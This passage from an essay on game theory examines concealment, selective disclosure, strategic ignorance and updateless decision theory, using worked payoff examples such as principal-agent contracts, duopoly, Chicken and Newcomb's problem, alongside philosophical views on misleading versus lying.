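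In the earlier case where she cannot check costs, she assigns probability *h* to the agent's being able to do the job for 0.4, whatever it claims, and makes one final offer. Offering 0.4 is worth 0.6*h* to her, since only a low-cost agent would accept. Paying a claimed cost of *c* is worth 1 − *c*. If the agent claims a cost of 1, paying it leaves her with nothing, so she offers 0.4 if she has even the slightest suspicion that the agent's cost is low.

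The agent should then claim less. The most she will pay is 1 − 0.6*h*, which leaves the agent with 0.6(1 − *h*). If she thinks there is an even chance that the agent is hiding a cheap method (*h* = 0.5), it can claim 0.7 and keep 0.3. The gain from concealment shrinks in proportion to her suspicion and disappears only if she is certain. An agent that expects to deal with her again may also refuse 0.4 to avoid revealing that it has a cheap method, and she would then have to decide how long to keep refusing to pay more.

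Economists have also studied principals who know that they may be missing something but have no probabilities for what it might be. In Gabriel Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), the principal knows some of the agent's actions, suspects that there are others, and chooses the contract with the best guaranteed result. That contract gives the agent a fixed share of whatever reward the agent produces.

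Suppose she knows that the agent can do the job at a cost of 0.4. If she offers it a share of 0.63, it makes 0.23 from the job, so it will switch to some unknown action only if that pays at least 0.23. Such an action must produce an average reward of at least 0.37, of which she keeps 37%, or about 0.135. If she offered only 0.4, the agent would make nothing from the job and might as well do something useless at no cost.

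This caution protects her against an agent that slacks, but not against one that overcharges. If the only useful action she knows of costs 1, no contract guarantees her anything. The 0.63 share is also more than the 0.4 she would have paid if she had felt sure she knew all the agent's options, so the agent gains from her suspicion that it has others, even when it has none.

Another source of information would help her more. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* studies a decision maker who relies on facts supplied by the parties her decision affects. It starts from the established result that competition between such parties limits their power to manipulate her. For example, a second builder who can also do the job for 0.4 has a strong reason to undercut a claim of 1. But the paper adds that if reporting is costly, the parties together typically never reveal everything, and the decision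 maker can sometimes do better by barring one of them from reporting.

### Revealing part of a plan

Agents can also choose which of their intentions to reveal. Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study a player, B, who can truthfully commit to some of its future moves before the other player, A, chooses. In their smallest example, A goes left or right, and B then picks one of two outcomes.

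| | Outcome B would reject | Outcome B would pick |
|---|---|---|
| A goes left | A gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |
| A goes right | A gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 2 |

A doesn't know what B will do, and judges each direction by the worst that could happen. The worst A can get is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so A goes right. B then picks the outcome that gives A 3 and B 2.

B wants A to go left, so it announces that if A does, B will pick the outcome that gives A 2. The announcement is true, and B would have made that choice anyway. A now expects at least 2 on the left, which is better than the 1 it fears on the right, so it goes left. B gets 3 instead of 2. A gets 2 instead of 3, even though learning B's true plan raised the payoff it can count on.

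B gains only because it conceals the other half of its plan. If B had also announced what it would do on the right, A would have seen a guaranteed payoff of 3 there and gone right, as it did when it knew nothing about B's plan.

The tactic does not always work. If A's two payoffs on the left were swapped, B's intended choice there would leave A with 0, and announcing it would only confirm A's fears.

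Artemov and Prud'homme extend this to longer games in which A and B take turns, each moving *n* times, with two options at every move. Such a game has 4ⁿ possible endings. They call an outcome *inducible* if, once B has revealed its own moves on the path to that outcome, staying on the path guarantees A a higher payoff than leaving it does, at each of A's turns. They prove that B can bring about any inducible outcome with at most *n* disclosures. With ten moves each, the game has more than a million endings, but B needs at most ten disclosures to reach an inducible one.

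The proof is short, because B moves only *n* times on any path and the definition already ensures that A will follow. It doesn't show how many endings are inducible. In an example with two moves each, A's payoffs at the sixteen endings run from 0 to 15, and only the endings where A gets 10, 11, 14 or 15 are inducible, so B can choose only among endings that are fairly good for A. B can be brief, but working out what to say may be hard, because B has to find the right path and Artemov and Prud'homme note that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the game.

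### How much depends on the listener

The result also depends heavily on A judging each option by its worst case. Suppose A instead thinks that, after a move right, B will pick the outcome worth 3 to A with probability *s*. Going right is then worth 1 + 2*s* on average. After B's announcement, going left is worth 2, so A goes left only if *s* is below one half. The announcement fails if A thinks B is more likely than not to pick the outcome worth 3.

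B's selective announcement fails if A knows B's payoffs. A can then work out what B will do on both sides, so it learns nothing new from the announcement, goes right and gets 3. Even without knowing B's payoffs, A could ask why B has described its plans for the left but not for the right.

Pessimism protects the buyers in Milgrom and Roberts's quality disclosure game, because the seller wants them to think well of the product. In Artemov and Prud'homme's game, B wants A to think badly of the right-hand side, so A's pessimism helps B. A cautious listener therefore has to consider which conclusion the speaker wants them to reach, rather than expect bad outcomes everywhere.

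Artemov and Prud'homme suggest that the same mechanism may affect listeners who follow other rules, because removing a possible outcome can change the result of any rule that depends on the set of outcomes. They leave the question to future work. In *Games with Communication*, Aucher, Maubert and colleagues also let one player make announcements about its strategy, but the other player responds by revising her preferences among her own strategies. Their framework is a more general starting point because it does not fix a single method of revision.

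### Outsiders who control what players know

A person can profit from selective disclosure without taking part in the game. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven", who has information that matters to the players but makes no moves. They also define an inducible set, which contains the outcomes that the maven can make the game's only equilibrium by passing on information. Their test differs from Artemov and Prud'homme's because the players respond to each other strategically instead of just guarding against the worst case. For two-player zero-sum games, Kamien and colleagues characterise the set and use it to derive a formula for the value of the maven's information.

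Such information can be valuable even to someone who never plays, as the example of the holder and the rival shows. Suppose the prior is 0.4, so the rival holds back, and an outsider has proof that the holder is incapable. The proof is worth 2 to the rival, which could then safely challenge. But a challenge would reduce the holder's payoff from 3 to −1, so the holder would pay up to 4 to keep the outsider quiet. If neither expects the other to bid, the outsider can earn more by staying silent than by informing the rival.

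Logicians have studied the subject using *epistemic logic*, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge. Its dynamic branch describes how announcements change what people know, including what they know about each other's knowledge. *What will they say?* (2010) points out that researchers in this field had described which announcements were possible, but had rarely examined which ones a self-interested agent would choose. Gerbrandy (2007), in *Communication strategies in games*, combined this logic with game theory to derive general results about the value of information. Artemov and Prud'homme credit Gerbrandy with showing that partial disclosure can do strictly better than full disclosure, as it does in their own example.

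*The Power of Knowledge in Games* (Parikh, Taşdemir and Witzel, 2011) focuses on a *knowledge manipulator*, an outsider who makes no moves in the game but decides what the players know about the situation and about each other's knowledge, and who receives a payoff at the end. In the paper's example, a wife chooses between Bach and Stravinsky, and then her husband chooses.

| | Husband picks Bach | Husband picks Stravinsky |
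|---|---|---|
| Wife picks Bach | wife 3, husband 2 | wife 0, husband 0 |
| Wife picks Stravinsky | wife 1, husband 1 | wife 2, husband 3 |

If the husband will see his wife's choice before he makes his own, she picks Bach and he follows. If he won't see it, the result depends on his temperament, which she knows. An "aggressive" husband compares the best possible payoffs and picks Stravinsky, which could give him 3, so she picks Stravinsky too. A "conservative" husband compares the worst possible payoffs, which are 1 from Bach and 0 from Stravinsky, so they both pick Bach.

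A manipulator who wants an aggressive husband to go to Stravinsky therefore has to keep him from learning what his wife chose. If the husband is conservative, both go to Bach whether or not he sees her choice. The same distinction applies to Artemov and Prud'homme's example, where an aggressive A would compare 2 on the left with 3 on the right and go right both before and after B's announcement.

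Parikh and colleagues also want to describe situations that differ only in what the players know about each other's knowledge, such as whether one player knows that the other knows where they are in the game. The usual notation for games, which groups the positions a player cannot tell apart, does not capture this. They therefore attach to each position a *Kripke structure*, a set of possible situations with a record of which ones each player cannot tell apart. The manipulator can then choose between telling each player a fact privately and telling both together, which may change how they act.

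Parikh and colleagues assume that the players do not ask what the manipulator is trying to achieve. They compare her to Shakespeare's Iago, who can ruin Othello only because Othello trusts him. They acknowledge that they could have treated her as another player, but chose not to because they think manipulators have a different role in real life. This makes her more powerful than she would be if the players wondered about her motives.

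### Whether misleading is better than lying

In Artemov and Prud'homme's example, B says nothing false, but what it says leaves A worse off. Many people would object that B manipulated A, because B chose its words for its own benefit, to produce a decision that A would not have made if it had known the whole plan. On this objection, saying only true things is not a sufficient defence, because speakers are also responsible for the effects they intend.

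But B does not give A a false belief, because A was already unsure what would happen on the right and still is. An agent that deliberately works slowly so that its principal will overestimate its costs goes further, since it intends her to believe something untrue. A capable holder does the same if it truthfully tells a rival that it has never tested a capability it knows will work.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether misleading someone with a true statement is better than lying. In *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997), Jonathan Adler defends the traditional view that it often is. A liar asserts the falsehood, but someone misled by a true statement draws the false conclusion herself and so bears some responsibility for it.

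Jennifer Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) rejects the general claim that misleading is better than lying. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. She asks whether he has put any peanuts in it. He could lie and say the meal is safe, but he disapproves of lying, so he truthfully says that he put no peanuts in. Saul thinks it absurd to regard this as even slightly better than the lie. She allows that we may learn something about a person's character from their preference for misleading over lying, and that the distinction can matter in special settings such as a courtroom.

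I find the example a convincing objection to the claim that misleading is always better, but the murder may be so bad that it hides a small difference.

 

### What rivals owe each other

A common reply to the moral objection is that rivals owe each other less candour than partners do. Albert Carr argued in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) that business resembles poker, in which players conceal their strength and nobody thinks worse of them for it, because everyone knows the rules. In war, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions similarly permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, but forbids killing or capturing an enemy by feigning surrender, because that would exploit a protection both sides need.

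American courts also put some of the burden on the listener. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied truthfully that his company had once had one in Zurich, but did not mention his own former account. In 1973 the Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, holding that the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston did not answer the question and pressed him.

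This reply is reasonable for a holder that hides its capability from a hostile rival, but it is much weaker for an agent that deceives the principal who employs it. Yet the strategies that depend on trust work best against a principal, because a rival expects concealment and is harder to fool. Deng and Li's agent can take the whole surplus only from a principal who never suspects it, and Parikh and colleagues' manipulator needs players who do not question her motives.

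People who use these tactics tend to judge them more kindly than the people they are used on. Todd Rogers and colleagues, in *Artful Paltering* (2017), define *paltering* as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. A seller who expects flat sales next year, for example, might say only that sales have grown steadily for ten years. Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, comparing paltering with making false statements and with leaving information out. In one pilot, more than half of the 184 executives surveyed said they had paltered in some or most of their negotiations.

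In the experiments, palterers tended to focus on having told the truth, while their targets focused on having been misled. Targets judged paltering especially harshly when it was a response to a direct question. Negotiators who paltered were likely to get a larger share of the value than those who told the truth, but they also raised the risk of ending without a deal and of damaging their reputations.

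Whether that risk deters an agent depends on what it would have earned by being honest. In the example above, a principal in Deng and Li's model who knows everything leaves the agent with nothing, so an agent she catches padding its costs is no worse off than one that never tried. Suppose instead that she splits the surplus with an agent she trusts, giving it 0.3 per job, and stops hiring any agent she catches. If the agent values each job at 90% of the one before, honesty is worth 3 in total. Padding its costs earns it 0.6 per job until she finds out. That is worth less than 3 in total if her chance of finding out after each job is more than about one in nine.

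## The case for staying ignorant and being known to be

An agent that hides what it knows has to keep the secret and may lose the trust of anyone who finds out. It avoids both problems if it never acquires the knowledge. Ignorance usually leads to worse decisions. *Strategic ignorance* means avoiding information anyway, because others will act differently once they know the agent lacks it.

### Threats that never arrive

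A threat works only if the victim receives it. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that a kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot reach the victim's friends or relatives, and that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Schelling's *Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) adds an example from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo has condemned a man to death and has no reason to torture him. When the man's sister pleads for his life, Angelo propositions her, and when she refuses, he threatens to torture her brother unless she gives in. The threat was useless to Angelo until he had someone to make it to, so the sister would have been better off if he had never learned who she was.

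Suppose a threatener demands 4 from a victim and commits itself, if the victim doesn't pay, to doing damage that would cost the victim 10 and itself 2. It has to commit before it knows whether the demand has reached the victim. If it thinks the demand will arrive with probability *r*, it expects 4*r* − 2(1 − *r*) = 6*r* − 2, so it makes the threat only when *r* is above 1/3.

| | Threatener is sure the message will arrive | Threatener is sure it will not |
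|---|---|---|
| Victim can receive messages | victim −4, threatener 4 | no threat, both 0 |
| Victim cannot receive messages | victim −10, threatener −2 | no threat, both 0 |

Being unreachable protects the victim only if the threatener knows it. Otherwise it is the worst position, because the victim never gets the chance to comply. Schelling therefore stresses that the victim should show deafness or disbelief before the other side commits itself. He thinks genuine ignorance may be the best protection, since it may convince the threatener more easily than pretence, but he warns that both sides lose if it fails to convince. He suggests that soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact and act as if they could not tell rioters apart, so that the crowd can see its threats are not getting through.

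Ignorance can also help an agent get its way. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online review of the book, describes two people who parachute into different parts of a mountain range and have to meet. One has a radio that can send but not receive, so she announces her position and waits. The other cannot argue with her, and spends two days climbing to her hill. Afterwards he learns that she broke the radio on purpose. The trick is risky if both try it, because each will wait on a different hill. Schelling describes the same risk for two people who bargain by letter, when each signs a final offer before the other's arrives.

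Knowing a secret can be dangerous. Schelling mentions a witness whom a criminal would kill to keep quiet. The witness would promise silence but may have no way to make the promise binding, and Schelling observes that nobody can convincingly commit to forgetting something. A passer-by who obviously saw nothing doesn't need to promise anything. In a simple bargaining experiment, *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (2011) confirmed Schelling's claim that ignorance can be a strength.

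### A firm that sees its competitor's output

Ignorance can be an advantage even when nobody makes a threat. Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, the price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that expects its competitor to make *q* earns the most by making (12 − *q*)/2. If neither sees the other's output before choosing its own, the only equilibrium is for each to make 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

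If B will see A's output before choosing its own, and A knows this, A can work out that B will respond to an output of *q* by producing (12 − *q*)/2. That leaves A with a profit of *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is highest when A produces 6. B then produces 3, the price falls to 3, and A earns 18 while B earns 9. Bertschinger and colleagues use the same kind of example and note that A now produces as much as it would if it had no competitor.

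The extra information lowers B's profit by 7. B could spite A by making 4 units anyway, which would cut A's profit to 12, but B's profit would fall from 9 to 8. A therefore expects B to back down.

A's belief that B is looking harms B, whether or not B looks. If B looks in secret, A assumes that B can't see its output and makes 4. B does best to make 4 as well, and both earn 16, so B loses nothing by looking. If A wrongly believes that B is looking, it makes 6, and B can earn at most 9 even though it has learned nothing.

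*Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) describes similar results from Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano's research on industrial espionage. An established firm may expand its capacity to keep a competitor out of the market, and the competitor has imperfect intelligence about whether it has done so. If both firms know how accurate the intelligence is, the established firm benefits from being spied on, and benefits more when the intelligence is better. But if only the competitor knows, better intelligence helps the competitor.

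### Neyman's larger game

The duopoly example compares two separate games, the kind of comparison Neyman rejected. We can build the single larger game he preferred by letting chance decide whether B sees A's output. A knows the probability, *v*, but not whether B has looked, so it must choose one output for both cases. A's equilibrium output is 12/(3 − *v*).

| Probability that B looks | A makes | B makes | A earns | B earns if it looks | B earns if it doesn't |
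|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 12.96 | 12.96 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

Each row is a separate game. Within a row, B earns the same whether or not it looks, so looking doesn't harm it, as Neyman's theorem requires. B loses only when *v* rises, and then it loses whether or not it looks.

Neyman correctly identifies the cause of the harm, but knowing the cause doesn't always help an agent decide whether to look. If B can look only by sending an inspector through A's front gate, it can't learn more without also changing A's beliefs, so it should count the whole loss of 7 against looking.

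An agent that can look without anyone noticing may gain a great deal. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* gives an example with two equally likely states of the world. A player earns 2 if she doesn't know the state, but only 1 if she knows it and her opponent is aware that she does, because he then changes his move. She earns 3 if she knows the state and he thinks she doesn't.

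Liu also finds an exception for players who do not assign exact probabilities. Such a player may believe only that a probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and may judge each act by its lowest expected payoff. Information can then harm her even if nobody else knows she has it, because it can widen the range. Suppose she has tossed a fair coin without looking at it, and someone tells her whether the result matches a second, unrelated event, whose probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If it matches, the probability of heads equals that of the second event, and if it doesn't, the probability of heads equals one minus that. Either way, a probability she knew to be 0.5 could now be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and she will turn down bets on heads that she would have accepted before.

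### When information helps everyone

Bassan and colleagues showed that better information is safe, even when everyone knows who has it, if one combination of payoffs is best for every player with that information. They prove that the players can then reach those payoffs in equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more.

Suppose two friends want to spend the day together, at the beach if it is sunny and at a museum if it rains. Sun and rain are equally likely. Each gets 2 if they both go to the right place and 0 otherwise. Without a forecast, the best they can do is agree on one place, which gives each of them 1 on average. With a forecast that both can see, each can get 2. Neither has any reason to exploit the other's knowledge of the weather, because they both want the same thing.

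The theorem does not guarantee that they will get 2. If each expects the other to go to the museum on a sunny day, neither gains by going to the beach alone, so both going to the museum is also an equilibrium.

Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any set of possible payoffs in which no single outcome is best for everyone, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player does better in an equilibrium with less information than in any equilibrium with more. We therefore cannot rule out harm from the possible payoffs alone, and have to examine how the game works. The result does not imply that information is harmful in every game with a conflict of interest. The two firms have no outcome that is best for both, since each would earn most if the other produced nothing.

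Bertschinger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying small changes in what players can observe. They prove that in almost every game, a slight increase in information can have negative value, unless we restrict which changes to the game are allowed.

### Why others doubt a claim not to have looked

An agent that says it hasn't looked at some information is hard to believe, because knowing it secretly usually does the agent no harm and often helps. If secret knowledge did harm the agent, others could trust it to avoid looking.

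Suppose A's machinery is unreliable, so that A makes 1 more or 1 less than it planned, with equal probability. If B looks, it can adjust to what A really made, which raises B's average profit by 0.25 whatever A planned. If looking in secret costs less than 0.25, B will look. A can work this out, so it plans to make 6, and B earns 9.25 before paying for the look. If B could prove that it had not looked, A would plan to make 4 and B would earn 16. B loses nearly 7 because it can't convince A that it would pass up a gain of 0.25.

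B can't solve this by promising not to look, because it would make the same promise if it intended to look. Even a firm that dislikes spying on principle earns 9 if A assumes every firm spies.

Secret knowledge is also hard to use without giving it away. In Wang's model, one player can see the other's hidden choice in every round and scores a point whenever he acts on it. The other player thinks he is guessing, and stops playing once her estimate of his success rate goes above some limit. Suppose she starts with an estimate of 1/4, based on the equivalent of four past rounds, and her limit is 1/2. He can score twice, which raises her estimate to 1/2, but a third success would raise it to 4/7 and end the game. A patient player therefore misses on purpose in the third round, scores in the fourth, and keeps alternating. If he values each round at less than about 62% of the one before, he does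 better to take the third point and let the game end.

Wang admits that a real opponent would probably notice such a regular pattern. If so, the informed player would have to give up even more of his advantage to keep it hidden.

### Making ignorance checkable

Inability is easier to prove than ignorance. Schelling cites time locks on bank vaults, which make threatening the staff pointless. A robber can see the lock, but he can't look into a clerk's memory to check that she doesn't know a combination. Agents therefore usually have to prove their ignorance indirectly, by showing that they had no opportunity to learn.

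One way to stay ignorant is to let somebody else hold the information. Schelling describes companies that hand their trade secrets to a statistical bureau, which commits to destroying the individual figures once it has computed the totals. Each company learns the average without learning anything about a particular competitor. A mediator can similarly compare two confidential offers and announce only whether they are compatible. Governments face the same problem when one agency collects income data for statistics and another wants it to catch tax evaders. People will answer the statisticians honestly only if they believe the tax collectors will never see the answers.

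These arrangements replace trust in the agent with trust in an intermediary, so they work only if the intermediary is more credible than the agent. A bureau with many clients has a reputation to protect, but a company that suspects the bureau of selling figures to a competitor is no better off.

A and B can do without an intermediary if they submit their outputs in sealed envelopes and open them together. B can't have responded to A's choice, so both can safely make 4. Showing that B couldn't have used the information is as good as showing that B didn't have it. B would do even better if it could irrevocably announce its output before A chose, because it would then be the leader and earn 18.

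It also helps if the agent has no choice. Schelling observes that the secret ballot protects voters from intimidation only because secrecy is compulsory. If voters could prove how they had voted, anyone threatening them could demand proof. Likewise, if a negotiator could read a confidential file but says she has chosen not to, the other side has to take her word for it. A rule that bars everyone in her position from reading the file is easier to check, and nobody will wonder why she in particular avoided it.

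### When observation is imperfect

B's disadvantage may also depend on how clearly it sees the first mover's choice. Kyle Bagwell's *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that the first mover's advantage disappears if the second mover's observation is even slightly noisy.

To see why, suppose that A can make only 4 or 6, that B can make only 4 or 3, and that B receives a report of A's output that is right 99% of the time. If B is certain that A will make 6, it will dismiss a report of 4 as an error and make 3 regardless. A's output then has no effect on B's, so A would earn 20 by making 4 but only 18 by making 6. A making 6 and B making 3 is therefore no longer an equilibrium. Both making 4 is an equilibrium, because B will dismiss any report of 6 as an error and A would earn only 12 by making 6. B then earns 16, the same as if it couldn't observe A's output at all.

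This result would be good for B, but it requires B to ignore a very accurate report because B is already certain what A will do. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that the result holds only for equilibria in which players do not randomise.

The example has another equilibrium, in which A makes 6 with probability 0.99 and 4 with probability 0.01. A report of 4 is then equally likely to be true or false, so B is indifferent between its two outputs and responds by making 3 about 49% of the time. This gives A enough reason to make 6 almost always. A earns about 17.97 and B about 9.06, nearly the same as when B sees A's output perfectly. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that nearly every two-player game has an equilibrium like this when the noise is small, and argued that a reasonable theory of how players choose between equilibria would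 select it.

Given their reply, it is risky for B to rely on a slightly blurred view of A's output for protection. Both outcomes are consistent with rational play, and B's profit depends on which one A expects. B is safer if it can show that it can't see A's output at all.

### Not looking as a sign of trustworthiness

Besides helping agents deal with opponents, ignorance can reassure a partner. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled this as the *envelope game* in *Cooperate without looking* (2015). In each round, one player receives a sealed envelope with the amount he could gain by betraying his partner written inside. He may open it before deciding whether to cooperate. His partner sees whether he opened it and whether he cooperated, then decides whether to continue the relationship.

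Suppose each player gains 1 from every round of cooperation, and the relationship has a 90% chance of continuing after each round. The first player then expects to gain 10 in total from cooperating. The envelope contains 2 with probability 0.8 and 20 with probability 0.2. If the first player betrays the partner, the partner loses 30.

A player who opens the envelope and finds 20 will betray his partner to take it, since the relationship is worth only 10 to him. She would lose 5.2 per round on average by dealing with such a player, so she leaves anyone she sees looking. A player who doesn't look can expect to gain only 5.6 by betraying her, so he cooperates. She can rely on him because he doesn't know when betraying her would gain him more than the relationship is worth.

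In general, a player who looks can be trusted only if the relationship is worth more to him than the largest temptation, whereas a player who doesn't look can be trusted if it is worth more than the average temptation. This may help explain why people value friends who agree to a favour without first asking how much trouble it will be. But not looking does not always make someone trustworthy. If half of the envelopes contained 20, the average temptation would be 11, and the player would do better to betray his partner without looking.

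The partner must also be able to see whether the envelope is open. If the player could look in secret, he could cooperate whenever he found 2 and wait for a 20, which would be worth about 17.1 instead of 10. A partner who suspected this would never start the relationship. The temptation to look in secret is much greater here than for firm B, which had only 0.25 to gain.

### Being known to reason well

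Skill at reasoning can cause similar problems, because it lets an agent work out things that others would rather it did not know. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, made this argument, which he called "smart losers", in a discussion of how human intelligence evolved.

In his model, players meet in pairs and choose whether to cooperate or defect. The results of most meetings become public, and players stop cooperating with anyone who has a record of defecting. Some results never become public, but only "smart" players can predict which ones. Smart players defect in those meetings because doing so won't damage their reputations.

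Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −4. If 40% of results stay private and a smart player can tell when to defect unseen, an ordinary player who cooperates with a smart one gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4 on average. Ordinary players as a group therefore do better to shun anyone they know to be smart. The smart player then gets nothing from meeting ordinary players, who still get 2 each from meeting one another. Promising to cooperate wouldn't help the smart player unless it could bind itself to act as if it couldn't tell which results would stay private, because everyone knows it would otherwise defect when that was safe.

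A smart player who passes for ordinary gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, so the best position is to be smart in secret. If the argument is right, we might expect evolution to have made people good at hiding their intelligence. Dai answers that our ancestors lived in small groups where people gossiped, so they would have had to act stupid nearly all the time and would have lost most of the benefits of being clever.

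The model is also narrow, because intelligence in it only lets a player see when cheating is safe. Intelligent partners are useful in other ways, such as by solving problems for the benefit of both sides. If a smart player's help were worth an extra 1 per meeting to an ordinary player, the ordinary player would average 0.6 instead of −0.4 and would have no reason to shun the smart one.

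## The case for fixing one's policy before learning

Intelligence wouldn't hurt the smart player in Dai's model if others could count on it to cooperate even in private, and firm B could safely look at A's output if A didn't expect B to adjust to what it saw. Some decision theorists conclude that such agents don't need to stay ignorant if they decide in advance how they will respond to anything they might learn, and then keep to that decision.

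Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It later became known as *updateless decision theory*, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an exact statement. A policy *f* assigns an act to every input the agent could receive. Before it looks at any input, the agent works out the expected utility of each policy:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E), summed over every possible course of events E

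U(E) is the utility of that course of events, and M(*f*, E) is its probability if the agent follows *f*. The agent picks the policy with the highest total. When an input arrives, the agent performs the act that the policy assigns to that input, without recalculating. An *updateless policy* is one that an agent chooses and follows in this way. An *updateful* agent instead waits for the input, revises its probabilities, and picks whatever act then looks best.

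An updateless agent can still respond to what it learns, because its policy can assign different acts to different inputs. When nobody else reacts to the policy, the best policy is to do the best thing after each input, so an updateless agent behaves like one that updates. The two may behave differently when other agents can predict the policy and respond to it.

Suppose firm B can bind itself to a policy and A knows the policy. B will make 5.5 units if A makes 1, and 12 units if A makes any other amount, which drives the price down to zero. A does best to make 1 unit, which earns A 5.5 and B 30.25. Seeing A's output therefore raises B's profit from 16 to 30.25 when B's policy is fixed, whereas it cut B's profit from 16 to 9 when B was free to react as it liked.

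Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, give a general reason to think in terms of policies. They argue that the sound advice behind Good's theorem is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. An agent that can choose any pattern of dependence can also choose to do the same thing whatever the answer is, so it has all its old options and some new ones. The agent need not learn the answer, since it could program a computer to place a bet according to a fact that the agent will never find out.

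Looking first is usually a way to do this, but Ahmed and Salow describe a case where it may not be. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, and you can judge its position only to within one place. If it points at 53, you can't rule out 52 or 54, so an even number seems twice as likely as an odd one. You then pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and lose. If the number is even, you make the opposite mistake. You would do better not to look, unless you could decide beforehand to refuse both bets and stick to that. (The example depends on a disputed account of perception, on which people can't always tell exactly what their evidence is.)

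### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | both 3 | Alice 1, other 4 |
| Alice goes straight | Alice 4, other 1 | both 0 |

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study a version with different payoffs, in which the other driver can predict Alice's policy perfectly. He moves first, and she sees his move before making hers. With the payoffs above, her four policies lead to the following outcomes.

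| Alice's policy | Other driver's best reply | Alice gets | Other driver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight whatever he does | swerve | 4 | 1 |
| Do the same as he does | swerve | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite of what he does | go straight | 1 | 4 |
| Swerve whatever he does | go straight | 1 | 4 |

An updateful Alice goes straight if he swerves, because she prefers 4 to 3, and swerves if he goes straight, because she prefers 1 to 0. Each choice is the best available when she makes it, but he can predict her choices, so he goes straight and she gets 1. An updateless Alice goes straight whatever he does, so he swerves and she gets 4. She has no reason to cover her eyes, since nothing she sees will change what she does.

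This works only against a driver who responds to her. Two drivers who both go straight whatever they learn will crash and get 0 each.

The policy can still spread. Suppose drivers meet at random, and uncommitted drivers yield to any driver they know to have committed. When two uncommitted drivers meet, each swerves half the time, which is an equilibrium and gives them 2 each on average. If drivers switch to whichever type is doing better, the committed type spreads until it makes up two thirds of the population. Everyone then averages about 1.33, less than if nobody could commit, and four in nine meetings are crashes between two committed drivers.

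### Newcomb's problem with closed and open boxes

Philosophers have debated fixed policies mostly through *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) uses Newcomb's problem to compare the main decision theories. *Causal decision theory* ranks acts only by what they bring about. It recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking both yields $1,000 more either way. *Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by how good the results are likely to be, given that one performs them. It recommends taking only the opaque box, because if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who do so average $990,000, while people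 who take both average $11,000. An updateless agent also takes only the opaque box, because the predictor responds to its policy.

If both boxes are transparent, a causal agent still takes both. So does an evidential agent, because once it can see the million, its choice is no longer evidence about whether the money is there. A predictor that foresees this leaves the large box empty. A comment on Abram Demski's *Coherent Care* gives the updateless answer, which is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. If the predictor fills the large box whenever it expects you to take only that box on seeing it full, this policy earns $990,010 on average.

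In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he thinks taking both boxes is rational in the transparent version, even though nearly everyone who does so leaves with $1,000 and nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that taking one box is rational. They developed *functional decision theory*, in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output everywhere it is in use, including in the predictor's model of the agent.

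The theories also disagree about whether to look inside the opaque box. In a variant that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will show you its contents unless you pay them $1. The predictor foresaw both whether you would pay and which boxes you would take.

| Agent | Takes, if it can't see the contents | Takes, if it sees the million | Pays to stay ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
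| Causal | both | both | no |
| Evidential | one | both | yes |
| Updateless or functional | one | one | no |

The evidential agent pays because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, it would pay up to $979,000. The payment protects it from its own later choice, much as strategic ignorance can protect an agent from other people's reactions. The causal agent doesn't pay, because it will take both boxes either way. Causal agents do sometimes refuse free information, though, as in Schwarz's example of the psychologist and the note. The updateless agent gets its million without paying, because looking won't change its choice.

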